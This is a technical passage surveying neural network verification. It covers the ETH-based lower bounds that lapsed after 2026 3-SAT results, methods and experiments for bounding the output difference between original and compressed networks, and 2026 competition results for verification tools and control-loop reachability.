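### What lapsed in October 2026

Froese and colleagues also claim that enumerating the regions is "essentially optimal", and Knauer and colleagues make a similar claim about listing vertices for the norms with p ≥ 2. Both claims depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999. The 3-SAT problem is to find true or false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each of the form "a or b or c". Under the hypothesis, solving it takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0.

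If ETH is true, no algorithm can find cliques of size k in time f(k) · n^o(k), where o(k) is an exponent that grows more slowly than k. Both hardness proofs turn clique problems into geometric problems whose dimension d is proportional to k. An algorithm that solved verification or norm maximisation in time n^o(d) would therefore find cliques fast enough to contradict ETH.

The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is false. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in about 2^(n log log n/√log n) steps, up to a constant factor in the exponent. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another, which an internal Claude model discovered. Both results have been formally proved in Lean. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow points out that the consequences of ETH may still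 be true, although ETH can no longer be used to prove them.

| Statement | Assumption | Status |
|---|---|---|
| No polynomial-time algorithm for verification, or for the largest p-norm over half-space polytopes | P ≠ NP | Stands |
| No algorithm with time f(d) · n^c for verification, or for the largest p-norm with p ≥ 2 | FPT ≠ W[1] | Stands |
| No algorithm with time n^o(d) for either problem | ETH | Lapses |
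| Enumerating regions or vertices is essentially optimal | ETH | Lapses |

FPT ≠ W[1], in the second row, rules out fewer algorithms than ETH did in the third. It is compatible with an algorithm that runs in time n^√d, which for 25 inputs would reduce n^25 to n^5. ETH excluded such an algorithm, and now nothing in the table does. ETH also implied FPT ≠ W[1], so there is now one less argument for that assumption, but Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, still treats it as a usable basis for lower bounds.

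The k × k Clique Hypothesis, which Stefan Szeider proposed after the refutation, would restore the third row. It states that no algorithm can decide in time 2^o(k log k) whether a graph whose points form a k × k grid has a clique with one point from each row. As Molter explains, this would again rule out a running time of f(k) · n^o(k) for ordinary cliques, and the two translations into geometry would carry the bound over to d. The new 3-SAT algorithms don't refute this hypothesis, because the direct ways of writing the grid problem as a formula need either too many variables or conditions that are too long.

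For methods that split on neurons, the number of neurons N matters more than the number of inputs, and here the loss is small. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) returns to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which says that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε > 0. The new algorithms are not fast enough to contradict it. The paper also shows that a translation from 3-SAT carries this bound over to another problem if the size grows at most proportionally. Katz and colleagues' translation meets this condition because it needs only a fixed number of neurons for each variable and each clause. If the hypothesis holds, no verifier can handle every network with N neurons in, say, 2^(N^0.99) steps.

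The refutation doesn't make any verification tool faster either. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is plain exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and conditions, which is more than any computer could store. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the technique behind today's practical 3-SAT solvers.

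## Bounding the largest difference between two networks

Engineers often shrink a trained network so that it runs on cheaper hardware. They remove neurons or connections (pruning), store the weights with fewer digits (quantisation), or train a smaller network to imitate the larger one. Tests on sample data don't show how far the two networks can differ on other inputs. A guarantee requires a number ε such that, for every input x in the chosen set X,

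‖f(x) − g(x)‖ ≤ ε,

where f is the original network and g is the compressed one. The smallest such ε is the largest norm of the difference f(x) − g(x) over X.

Engineers can use this number to transfer proofs from one network to the other. If every output of g is more than ε away from the forbidden region, no output of f can lie in that region. For a classifier, the margin is the correct label's score minus the highest other score. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) uses the fact that the margin changes by at most 2ε if each score changes by at most ε, because the correct score can fall by ε while another rises by ε. So if a pruned network's margin stays above 2ε on the whole input set, the original network also classifies every input in the set correctly.

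### One network that computes the difference

In 2022, Xiang and Shao reduced the problem to an ordinary reachable set by merging f and g into one network:

1. The first layer stacks the weight matrices of f and g, so both halves receive the same input.
2. The following layers compute the two halves side by side, with zero weights between them.
3. If g has fewer layers, extra layers copy its last hidden values unchanged until f reaches its output layer.
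4. A final layer subtracts the outputs of g from those of f.

The copied values have already passed through a ReLU, so they are never negative and another ReLU wouldn't change them. The extra layers therefore add no unstable neurons.

Suppose compression changes one bias in the small network, so that the copy computes h1′ = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.1) instead of h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1). The merged network then outputs h1 − h1′ in both coordinates. This difference is 0 while x1 + x2 ≤ 1, rises to 0.1 as x1 + x2 goes from 1 to 1.1, and stays there after that. The reachable set is the segment from (0, 0) to (0.1, 0.1). The norm is largest at the vertex (0.1, 0.1), so ε is 0.1 for the infinity norm and about 0.14 for the 2-norm. The merged network has four regions in the input square, one more than the original.

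Xiang and Shao call ε the approximate bisimulation error. It should be the infimum of all values of ε for which the networks stay within ε of each other, but their printed definition takes the supremum. That supremum is infinite, because two networks that stay within 0.1 of each other also stay within 1 or 1,000. Another of their formulas compares outputs that may come from different inputs. For two identical copies of the small network, it would give 2, the distance between (1, 1) and (1, −1), instead of 0. The formula for the merged network uses the same input for both halves, so neither mistake affects the computation.

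*Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* (Prabhakar, 2021) uses the same term for a condition on the weights. Neurons in one layer can form a group if they have the same bias and activation function and receive the same total weight from each group in the previous layer. For example, one neuron may receive weights 1 and 3 from a group of two, and another may receive 2 and 2, so both totals are 4. Merging each group into one neuron gives a smaller network that computes exactly the same function. Few networks contain many such neurons, so an approximate version allows the biases and totals to differ slightly and bounds the resulting change in the output.

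### What the compressed networks saved

Xiang and Shao first took a random network with five hidden layers of 50 neurons and trained a network with two layers of 10 to imitate it. They obtained ε = 26.12. Whether this error is large depends on the range of the outputs, which the paper shows only in a plot.

They then compressed 27 ACAS Xu networks from six hidden layers of 50 neurons each to two hidden layers of 10 neurons each, and checked property 3. They enlarged the forbidden region by ε to account for the compression error. The table groups their results.

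| Result from the compressed network | Networks | ε | Time to verify the originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved the original safe | 18 | 0.0013 to 0.0254 | 446 s |
| Inconclusive, original safe | 6 | 0.0369 to 0.1838 | 1,783 s |
| Inconclusive, original unsafe | 3 | 0.0018 to 0.0067 | 9 s |

Verifying all 27 originals took about 2,238 seconds. Verifying the compressed networks took only 13 seconds, but rechecking the nine inconclusive cases on the originals took another 1,792. This saved about 433 seconds, or roughly a fifth. The saving was small because verifying the compressed networks was mostly conclusive on problems that were already quick. The five slowest originals were all among the inconclusive cases.

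These figures don't include the time taken to compute ε, which the paper doesn't report. The merged network contains all 300 neurons of the original, plus 20 from the compressed network, so it has at least as many regions as the original. Computing ε exactly would therefore probably take longer than computing the original's reachable set, and that set would be enough to settle property 3 directly. To save time overall, the method has to find each ε in less than 16 seconds on average, or reuse it. Engineers can reuse ε for any other property with the same input set, but they have to compute it again for a larger one.

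### Reducing and repairing controllers

Reuse is easier in a control loop, where a verifier has to analyse the same network at every time step. Xiang and Shao (2023), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems*, replaced a cruise controller that had five hidden layers of 20 neurons with a smaller one that had two layers of five. They computed the largest difference between the two, ρ = 1.0234, and used the smaller controller to check that a car keeps its distance for three seconds after the car in front brakes, which takes 300 steps of 0.01 seconds. The computation took 1.1 seconds instead of 12.4. They say that one normally computes ρ once, in advance.

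To cover the original controller's outputs, the program must enlarge the smaller controller's output set by ρ in every direction. The printed proposition and algorithm enlarge it by only ρ/2, which is unsound. For example, if the original always outputs 1 and the smaller controller always outputs 0, then ρ = 1, but enlarging {0} by ½ doesn't reach 1. The safety result therefore holds only if the program used the full ρ. The controller's inputs must also stay within the set for which ρ was computed, and the printed algorithm doesn't check this.

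If the difference is too large, developers can retrain the compressed network. Mo, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Repair for Feedforward Neural Networks Based on Model Equivalence Evaluation*, use the merged network to find the largest difference in each output. They add a fraction of that difference to the compressed network's outputs on sample inputs, retrain the network on these new targets, and repeat. They avoid training directly on the original network's outputs because they expect this to cause overfitting and reduce accuracy. But their correction is the same for every input, so it also raises outputs that were already too high. If the algorithm runs out of time, it returns the current network, so the user has to check whether the repair succeeded.

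### Why separate enclosures lose the cancellation

An exact method keeps both halves of the merged network as functions of the same input, so whatever they have in common cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Most over-approximations lose this cancellation. *ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) gives the example of 2.1x and 2x for x between −1 and 1. The difference is 0.1x, which lies between −0.1 and 0.1. Subtracting the two ranges instead gives −4.1 to 4.1, the same kind of error that interval arithmetic makes with x − x.

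The table shows the same effect for the small network and its copy with the changed bias. It gives the range of the difference between their first outputs.

| Method | Range of the difference |
|---|---|
| Boxes on the merged network | −1.9 to 2 |
| Triangle relaxation of the merged network | −1.425 to 1.5 |
| Exact range of each network, then subtraction | −1 to 1 |
| Exact set of the merged network | 0 to 0.1 |

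Even the exact ranges of the two networks give a bound ten times too large. The triangle relaxation gives a still looser bound, although it gives both networks the same input. At the input (1, 0), it allows both hidden neurons of the original network to output ¾ while those of the copy output 0. The actual networks cannot do this, because their corresponding neurons receive almost the same value.

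Paulsen and colleagues tested whether existing tools could prove that a network equals itself. They merged two identical copies of the network, so the true difference between the outputs was always zero. DeepPoly couldn't prove this however long it ran, and ReluVal timed out after several hours.

### Tracking the difference layer by layer

Differential verification bounds the difference between corresponding neurons in every layer, instead of subtracting only at the end. It requires networks with matching layers, although a pruned network can keep its removed neurons as rows of zeros. Suppose h and h′ are the values entering a layer in the two networks, and W and W′ are the weights. Then

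Wh − W′h′ = W(h − h′) + (W − W′)h′,

plus the difference between the biases. The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the second adds what the changed weights contribute. If the weights are nearly equal, the second term is small even when h′ itself has a wide range.

If the inputs to two corresponding ReLUs differ by d, their outputs differ by an amount between 0 and d. The output difference is exactly d if both neurons are always on, and 0 if both are always off. ReluDiff distinguishes nine cases, because each of the two neurons can be always on, always off or unstable.

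For the small network and its copy, the values entering h1 and h1′ differ by exactly 0.1, so their outputs differ by between 0 and 0.1. Since the second neurons are identical, both outputs of the merged network also lie between 0 and 0.1. This range gives the exact maximum of all three norms without solving a linear program or splitting the input set.

If the bound isn't tight enough, ReluDiff splits the input box along the input that most affects the difference between the two networks. ReluVal instead chooses the input that most affects a single network's output. In one of the paper's examples, ReluVal would split x1, although the networks differ mainly in how they use x2. The experiments covered ACAS Xu, handwritten digits and human activity recognition. ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 properties, while no other tool proved more than 413.

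### Keeping more of the linear relations

When a neuron is unstable, ReluDiff often has to replace a formula in the inputs with two fixed numbers, which loses further cancellation. Its successor, *NeuroDiff* (Paulsen and Wang, 2020), instead bounds the difference after the ReLU between two tilted planes, so the bounds still depend on the difference before the ReLU. It can also give a neuron's difference its own symbol, so that errors from that neuron can partly cancel in later layers.

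One example in the paper has two inputs between −2 and 2, and the compressed network rounds every weight to a whole number. The bounds on the output difference improved at each step:

- separate bounds for each network: −21.83 to 21.12
- ReluDiff: −3.11 to 2.56
- tilted planes: −1.97 to 1.42
- tilted planes and one extra symbol: −1.65 to 1.18.

Adding a symbol for every unstable neuron takes more computation and can reduce the benefit, so the tool uses rules of thumb to decide where to add one.

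In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) apply the idea to zonotopes. Their tool, VeryDiff, propagates one zonotope for each network and a third for the difference. The three zonotopes share multipliers, which preserves the relations between them. The difference zonotope gains a new generator in only three of the nine ReLU cases. Each test problem consists of two networks, an input region and a limit ε, and the same two networks can appear in many problems with different regions. The table shows the number of problems in which each tool proved that the networks stay within ε of each other, and the number in which it found an input with a larger difference.

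| Tool | ACAS Xu, proved | ACAS Xu, refuted | Digits, proved | Digits, refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeryDiff | 150 | 153 | 352 | 62 |
| α,β-CROWN | 121 | 150 | 175 | 110 |
| Marabou | 110 | 109 | 10 | 24 |
| NNEquiv | 37 | 142 | 0 | 103 |

NNEquiv uses star sets but doesn't track the difference between the weights. α,β-CROWN analyses the merged network like any other network, and its attacks probably explain why it found more violations on the digits. On the ACAS Xu problems that both tools solved, VeryDiff was typically about 15 times as fast. It splits only the input box, so it isn't guaranteed to be complete. Its advantage can shrink when the two networks' weights differ more.

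### The same label instead of similar scores

For a classifier, engineers may care only whether both networks choose the same label. Teuber and colleagues prove that finding an input on which the networks disagree is NP-complete. They also found that tracking the difference between the networks slows down the proof that their labels match. Bounding the change in each score by 0.1 doesn't guarantee the same label, because even a tiny change can switch the label when the original network's top two scores are equal.

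They therefore require the same label only where the original network is confident. Classifiers often convert scores into confidences with the softmax function, which takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. If one label has a confidence of at least δ, all the others together have at most 1 − δ. Its score must then exceed every other score by at least

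ln(δ/(1 − δ)).

For δ = 0.9, this lead is about 2.2. If no score differs by more than ε between the two networks, the lead can change by at most 2ε. With ε = 1.09, the compressed network therefore gives the same label wherever the original is at least 90 percent confident.

VeryDiff proved 77 such guarantees for networks that classify particle jets at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, while α,β-CROWN proved 18. These guarantees cover large parts of the input space rather than small boxes around individual examples. They apply only to inputs that the original network classifies with high enough confidence, so the compressed network may label other inputs differently.

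### Quantisation and rounding errors

Cooke, Mo and Xiang (2023), in *Guaranteed Quantization Error Computation for Neural Network Model Compression*, applied the merged network to rounded weights. Their random network had one input and three hidden layers of 50 neurons. Cutting off every weight and bias after four decimal places reduced its size from 35.0 to 19.6 kilobytes. For inputs between 0 and 1, the guaranteed error was 0.5008, about 5,000 times the largest change to any single weight, because the changes add up within a layer and later layers can amplify them. The paper describes this error as very small compared with the range of the outputs.

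This experiment rounds only the weights. Many quantised networks also round the values passed between layers, and replace any value too large for the number format with the largest one it can store. *QEBVerif* (2022) first bounds the difference layer by layer. If this is inconclusive, it encodes both networks exactly as a mixed-integer program, which makes the method complete but often takes much longer.

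In *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026) handle rounding and clamping in a single step. They compared their method with QEBVerif's layer-by-layer analysis on ACAS Xu. For the two smallest input sets, constrained zonotopes gave error bounds that were about 70 to 85 percent narrower and took 65 to 80 percent less time. Plain zonotopes were nearly 300 times as fast on average, with competitive bounds.

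An existing proof about the original network can also speed up verification of a compressed version. *MUC-G4* (2025) reuses combinations of neuron states that a verifier has already ruled out for the original network. These combinations carried over better to quantised networks than to pruned ones, which suggests that rounding preserves more of the activation pattern. The overall running time was still unsatisfactory, partly because the method used a conventional linear programming solver for each remaining case. *SimCert* (2026) proposes a probabilistic certificate that the original and compressed networks behave similarly, rather than a proof for every input.

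Even an uncompressed network differs slightly from the program that runs it, because computers round the result of each operation. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) bounds this difference with a rule much like the one for changed weights. If D is the largest deviation after one layer, the deviation after the next is at most αD + β. Here α is how much the layer can amplify the existing error, and β is the new rounding error, which grows with the size of the values entering the layer. Bounding those values therefore bounds the rounding error, and running the network at high precision on a particular input can tighten both bounds.

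## What verification tools compute, how fast and how precisely

Engineers rarely program these methods themselves. They can choose from about a dozen verification tools, most of which combine several representations. Some tools compute a set that contains all the outputs, while others compute only the bound needed to check a given property.

### Tools that propagate sets

NNV, a MATLAB tool from Vanderbilt University, passes star sets through the network layer by layer. The developers' description in the competition report by Ladner and colleagues sets out how NNV moves from fast methods to exact ones:

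1. NNV runs the network on a fixed number of sample inputs. If an output is forbidden, it reports the counterexample and stops.
2. Otherwise it computes a relaxed star, which skips some of the linear programs.
3. If the relaxed star overlaps the forbidden region, NNV computes a tighter approximate star. A zonotope first identifies neurons that are certainly stable, so only the others need linear programs.
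4. If the result is still inconclusive and the network is small enough, NNV computes exact stars until it settles the property or runs out of time.

Suppose the small network must keep y1 at or below 1.2. Sampling finds no violation. A relaxed star with loose neuron ranges might bound y1 by 2.4, and the approximate star bounds it by 1.5, so neither proves the property. The exact stars, which are the two arms of the V, prove it because y1 is at most 1 on both. If the limit were 1.5, NNV would have stopped at the third step, the approximate star.

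NNV's developers choose the starting step separately for each benchmark. For networks too large to analyze with star sets, NNV also offers conformal prediction, which estimates the outputs from sample runs. The resulting guarantees hold only with a certain probability.

n2v is a successor to NNV written in Python, and it entered the competition for the first time in 2026. It can propagate stars, zonotopes or boxes. nnenum, from Stony Brook University, also relies on stars, but it uses zonotopes and linear bounds to avoid exact splitting where it can.

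CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, propagates zonotopes for many input boxes at once on a GPU. It repeatedly narrows down the inputs that could still be unsafe and can split both inputs and neurons. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, uses several kinds of zonotopes. It splits the input set for small networks and individual neurons for large ReLU networks.

### Tools that bound only what the property needs

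α,β-CROWN starts from the property and works backwards, using backward substitution and branch and bound. To prove the limit y1 ≤ 1.2, it never computes a range for y2. A new property requires a new computation, although the program can reuse the bounds on the hidden neurons.

The tool processes many cases in parallel on a GPU and adds cutting planes to tighten the bounds. For smaller networks, it can also solve a mixed-integer program. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tool's developers had just added a step that discards the parts of a case already proved safe, which cut the running time by more than half on one group of control problems.

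NeuralSAT combines such bounds with conflict-driven clause learning, a technique from 3-SAT solvers. When it finds an impossible combination of neuron states, it records the combination and skips every later case that contains it. In the small network, for example, it might record that the two neurons can't both be strictly positive.

The difference between the two groups matters when someone needs the shape of the output set. Khalife and colleagues drew the output set of an aircraft controller with 27 inputs, 128 tanh neurons and four outputs. CORA returned a zonotope in 0.19 seconds. α-CROWN, the bounding method inside α,β-CROWN, had to compute a separate bound for each of 360 directions, which took 3.6 seconds. Bounding NNV's star in the same 360 directions took 18.6 seconds.

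### The 2026 competition

Eleven teams entered 13 tools in the 2026 competition. A benchmark is a group of related problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct answer earns 10 points, whether the tool proves the property or finds a counterexample. A wrong answer loses 150 points and "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if the guess is right more than 15 times out of 16.

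The organisers scale the points on each benchmark so that the best tool receives 100, and add up the results. The regular track had 24 benchmarks, so the highest possible score was 2,400. The table shows the scores of the eight tools most relevant here, with their results on the 186 ACAS Xu problems. The property holds in 139 of these problems and is violated in 47.

| Tool | Main method | Score | ACAS Xu: proved | ACAS Xu: violations found |
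|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Linear bounds, splitting | 2,344.0 | 139 | 47 |
| Vibecheck | Mixed | 2,278.6 | 139 | 47 |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes, splitting | 1,813.6 | 139 | 47 |
| NeuralSAT | Linear bounds, clause learning | 1,725.5 | 139 | 44 |
| NNV | Stars | 1,149.5 | 130 | 47 |
| CORA | Zonotopes, splitting | 1,055.5 | 137 | 47 |
| n2v | Stars, zonotopes, boxes | 984.5 | 80 | 38 |
| nnenum | Stars | 489.3 | 139 | 44 |

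α,β-CROWN also won in 2025. That year NeuralSAT came second and PyRAT third, followed by CORA, NNV and nnenum. The exchange of places between NeuralSAT and PyRAT came from penalties. In 2026 the organisers counted 94 of NeuralSAT's answers as incorrect, which wiped out its points on two benchmarks. If it had answered "unknown" in those 94 cases, it would have scored about 1,866 and finished third.

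Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, a new tool, in two months by directing Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, which wrote the code. Vibecheck combines published methods (zonotopes, stars, linear bounds and mixed-integer programming) with a fast branch-and-bound solver for GPUs that its developers describe as "maybe new". It settled 3,108 problems in the regular track, 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, and the organisers counted none of its answers as incorrect. Its score was more than four times that of nnenum, the same group's older tool.

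### ACAS Xu: why splitting matters more than the representation

Six of the eight tools proved at least 137 of the 139 true ACAS Xu properties, although they use different representations (stars, zonotopes and linear bounds). The ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs and 300 neurons, so any of these representations becomes precise enough after some splitting.

Two other entrants show how much splitting contributes. SuperSimple, a baseline by Konstantin Kaulen, searches for a counterexample and then computes linear bounds once, without splitting. It proved 54 properties. Agate, an unfinished tool by David Shriver, splits the input set and uses interval boxes, which are much looser than SuperSimple's bounds. It proved 85. The comparison isn't exact, because Agate ran on a GPU and SuperSimple did not.

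The running times also favour fast bounds with splitting. For the first 45 problems, which are property 1 on each of the 45 networks, PyRAT took between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds each, a little over a minute in total. Face lattices had taken almost nine hours for the same problems in 2020, partly because they describe the whole exact set.

| Tool | Time per network, property 1 |
|---|---|
| PyRAT | 1.1 to 2.8 s |
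| CORA | 2.1 to 7.8 s |
| Vibecheck | 3.3 to 5.4 s |
| NeuralSAT | 11 to 31 s |
| nnenum | 1.0 to 78 s |
| NNV | 19 to 98 s, one timeout |

These figures exclude start-up time, which ranged from about one to eight seconds for the tools in this table. α,β-CROWN usually took about two seconds to start.

On property 4, whose input set is much smaller, nnenum was often the fastest tool, typically taking about 0.2 seconds, compared with about 1.4 for α,β-CROWN and 18 for NNV. Few neurons are unstable over a small input set, so a star splits into few pieces or none. The hardest problem was a case where property 2 holds. α,β-CROWN and PyRAT took about 13 seconds, nnenum took 67, and neither CORA nor NNV finished within the 116-second limit.

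### One pass without splitting

Khalife and colleagues also timed the single-pass bounds on property 1 of ACAS Xu. The table lists the average time per network and the average width of the range for the "clear of conflict" score.

| Method | Time | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Zonotopes (CORA) | 0.16 s | 5,241.5 |
| Linear bounds (α-CROWN) | 3.1 s | 373.3 |
| Approximate stars (NNV) | 5.9 s | 332.0 |

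CORA's range is by far the widest, but its pass is about 37 times as fast as NNV's. In the time NNV takes for one pass, CORA could split every input range in half and process all 32 resulting boxes. This helps explain why CORA settled property 1 faster than NNV in the competition. The competition version of CORA also ran on a GPU, while NNV computed its stars on CPU cores.

In Khalife and colleagues' tests on random tanh networks, α-CROWN's running time depended mainly on depth. It took 3 to 4 seconds with two hidden layers and about 22 seconds with six, whether the layers had 16 neurons or 64. NNV's time grew with both depth and width, from 0.3 seconds for the smallest networks to 22 seconds for the largest. CORA never took more than 0.13 seconds. α-CROWN ran on a cloud GPU and the other two on a desktop computer, so the growth in each tool's time is more informative than the absolute times.

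### More inputs and larger networks

The tools differ much more on other benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of problems each tool settled correctly. A dash means the tool has no result.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Parameters | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | CORA | NNV | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice networks | 2 | 17,000 to 67 million | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 63 | 44 |
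| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | 100 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 95 | 98 |
| Sentence classifiers | 30 | 4,000 | 100 | 89 | 97 | 83 | 83 | 78 |
| Aircraft maintenance | 400 to 800 | 60,000 to 262,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 73 | 100 | 100 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 80 | 69 | 60 | – | 53 | – |
| Tiny ImageNet photographs | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 89 | 68 | 55 | – | 45 | – |

Stars do worst, relative to the other methods, on the lattice networks, which have only two inputs. These networks can have millions of parameters, and the input set is the whole square from −2 to 2, so many neurons can switch. Even with few inputs, then, stars are practical only if the network is small or most of its neurons are stable.

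The sentence classifiers have a single hidden layer of 128 neurons, fewer than half as many as an ACAS Xu network, but they have 30 inputs. Halving the range of every input would produce about a billion boxes, so a tool has to choose its splits carefully or split on neurons instead. Within the 20-second limit, CORA, NNV and nnenum each proved between 254 and 262 of the 418 true properties, PyRAT proved 387, and α,β-CROWN proved all 418.

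Tools can verify networks with many inputs if the set of allowed inputs is small enough. Five of the six tools settled all the aircraft maintenance problems, which have hundreds of inputs. The sixth, CORA, proved all 45 true properties but found none of the 17 violations. On VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each.

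The way a network is written also affects the results. For one benchmark, a program called ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with more unstable neurons. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 120 problems, while PyRAT settled 78 percent and NNV 48 percent.

Networks trained to have tight bounds can still be hard to verify. Kaulen trained six image classifiers with MTL-IBP and ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness properties, allowing 1,000 seconds for each. α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of them (about 5 percent). Kaulen then chose 60 properties of varying difficulty as a competition benchmark, including 18 that had timed out. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60, Vibecheck 33, PyRAT 16 and NNV three.

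### What the scores leave out

The total score favors tools that support many kinds of network, because a missing benchmark counts as zero. CORA appears in the results of only 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks, and NNV in 19. Dividing CORA's score by 13 would overstate its average score on the benchmarks it entered, because its team also entered four on which CORA solved nothing.

The teams also used different hardware. They chose from cloud computers of equal cost, and most picked one with a GPU and 32 virtual processor cores. nnenum used a machine with 64 cores and no GPU. NNV used the GPU machine, but only its probabilistic method runs on the GPU. Its star-set computations therefore had half as many cores as nnenum's. The scores compare complete programs, including their hardware and tuning, rather than representations.

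In 2025, the organisers dropped the bonus for fast answers, so a proof that takes 1 second earns the same points as one that takes 100 seconds, as long as both finish within the time limit.

Agate finished with a score of zero, but this is a poor measure of interval arithmetic because a last-minute bug spoiled the counterexamples Agate submitted. The organisers counted 955 of its answers as incorrect and accepted all 254 of its proofs.

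A tool can also correctly report that a property holds without having proved it. SobolBox runs the network on many well-spread inputs, searches for extreme outputs, and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer states that such answers are unsound. All 115 of these answers on ACAS Xu were correct, and SobolBox scored higher there than n2v, which computes enclosures. On a benchmark of image-generating networks, however, SobolBox lost all the points it had earned because of two wrong answers.

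The competition organisers can't check proofs, so they accept "holds" unless another tool submits a valid counterexample. On a benchmark of 200 problems about vision transformers, the tool ACT reported that every property holds, while α,β-CROWN proved only 123. ACT may be right about the other 77, but the organisers can't confirm it.

Two benchmarks address this gap. One consists of 3-SAT formulas translated into ReLU networks, so the organisers know the answers in advance. The other, SoundnessBench, contains networks with counterexamples that ordinary attacks rarely find. CORA and PyRAT settled few of its 60 problems but gave no wrong answers. α,β-CROWN settled 59 and got one wrong, and NeuralSAT got eight wrong.

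### Controllers in a loop

To verify a control loop, a tool needs a set of possible states at every step, so a yes-or-no answer about one run of the network is not enough. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) tested four tools on 12 control-loop problems: CORA, JuliaReach, immrax and CROWN-Reach, which extends α,β-CROWN to control loops.

The following controller shows how errors can accumulate. Let x be a position between −1 and 1, and let the network compute

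u = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x),

which equals −x. At each step the position changes to x + u/2 = x/2, so its range halves. If a program passes on only the range of u, which is −1 to 1, it loses the relation between u and x. It then adds half of this range to the range of x and gets −1.5 to 1.5. The computed range grows by half at every step, although the program bounded u exactly for the range it was given.

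A zonotope keeps most of the relation between x and u. Bounding each of the two ReLUs with the usual parallelogram gives u = −x + ¼ε1 − ¼ε2, where ε1 and ε2 lie between −1 and 1. The next position is then x/2 + ⅛ε1 − ⅛ε2, which lies between −0.75 and 0.75.

| Method | Largest position after 1 step | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Zonotope | 0.75 | 0.056 |
| Separate ranges for x and u | 1.5 | 57.7 |

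The tools therefore track how the control signal depends on the state through the loop. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach represent the state with Taylor models, which are polynomials in the initial state plus an interval for the remaining error. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which can include products of the multipliers.

The table gives the time each tool took to prove the specification. The number in brackets is the number of parts the tool divided the set of initial states into.

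| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Oscillating cart, ReLU controller | 9.0 s | 2.9 s (12) | 65.6 s (240) |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | 411.6 s | 134.9 s (640) | not proved |
| Robot navigation, set-based training | 2.3 s | 22.5 s (25) | 7.6 s |
| Quadrotor | 33.4 s | 3,465.8 s (1,024) | not proved |

In the navigation problem, a robot must avoid an obstacle and reach a goal. Both controllers have two hidden layers of 64 ReLU neurons, but the developers trained one on sets of inputs and the other on single points. CORA verified the set-trained controller about 180 times as fast as the other. As with interval bound propagation, the training method affected verification time far more than network size did.

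No tool verified the spacecraft docking problem for the full set of initial states, though JuliaReach succeeded after its developers halved the range of initial speeds. Simulations stayed stable, but CORA's computed set grew out of control. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear safety condition, which limits speed according to distance. That can't fully explain CORA's failure, because the computed positions spread out before CORA checks them against the condition.

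Frequent control steps may make verification harder, because every step adds error. One controller balances a pole on a cart and acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, or 500 times. If each step made the computed reachable set 1 percent too wide, the set would be 22 percent too wide after 20 steps and about 145 times the correct width after 500, unless the controller shrank it. CORA's developers verified this controller only after reducing each initial range to 40 percent of its original width. With four state variables, this leaves about 2.6 percent of the original volume.

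The way a tool models the control loop can change the answer, so each result is valid only for the loop that the tool modelled. immrax assumes that the controller reacts continuously, while the other tools update the control signal at fixed times. For a pendulum controller, the other tools proved the specification, but immrax found a violation.

Another problem is VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu that advises pilots to climb or descend. Its specification covers every acceleration with which the pilot may follow the advice, but the tools used simple fixed rules for choosing the acceleration. CORA and CROWN-Reach proved safety for two of four initial climb rates when the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration. Only one of those two remains safe when the pilot always chooses the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest together.

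All these controllers are small, with at most about 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. The difficulty of verifying a closed loop comes from the number of steps and the machine's equations as well as the network.

### Rounding errors

Verifiers and networks both compute with floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits. In 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers near 100 million are 8 apart. Adding 1 to 100,000,000 therefore has no effect, so (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Two programs that add the same terms in different orders can therefore get different outputs from the same network and input.

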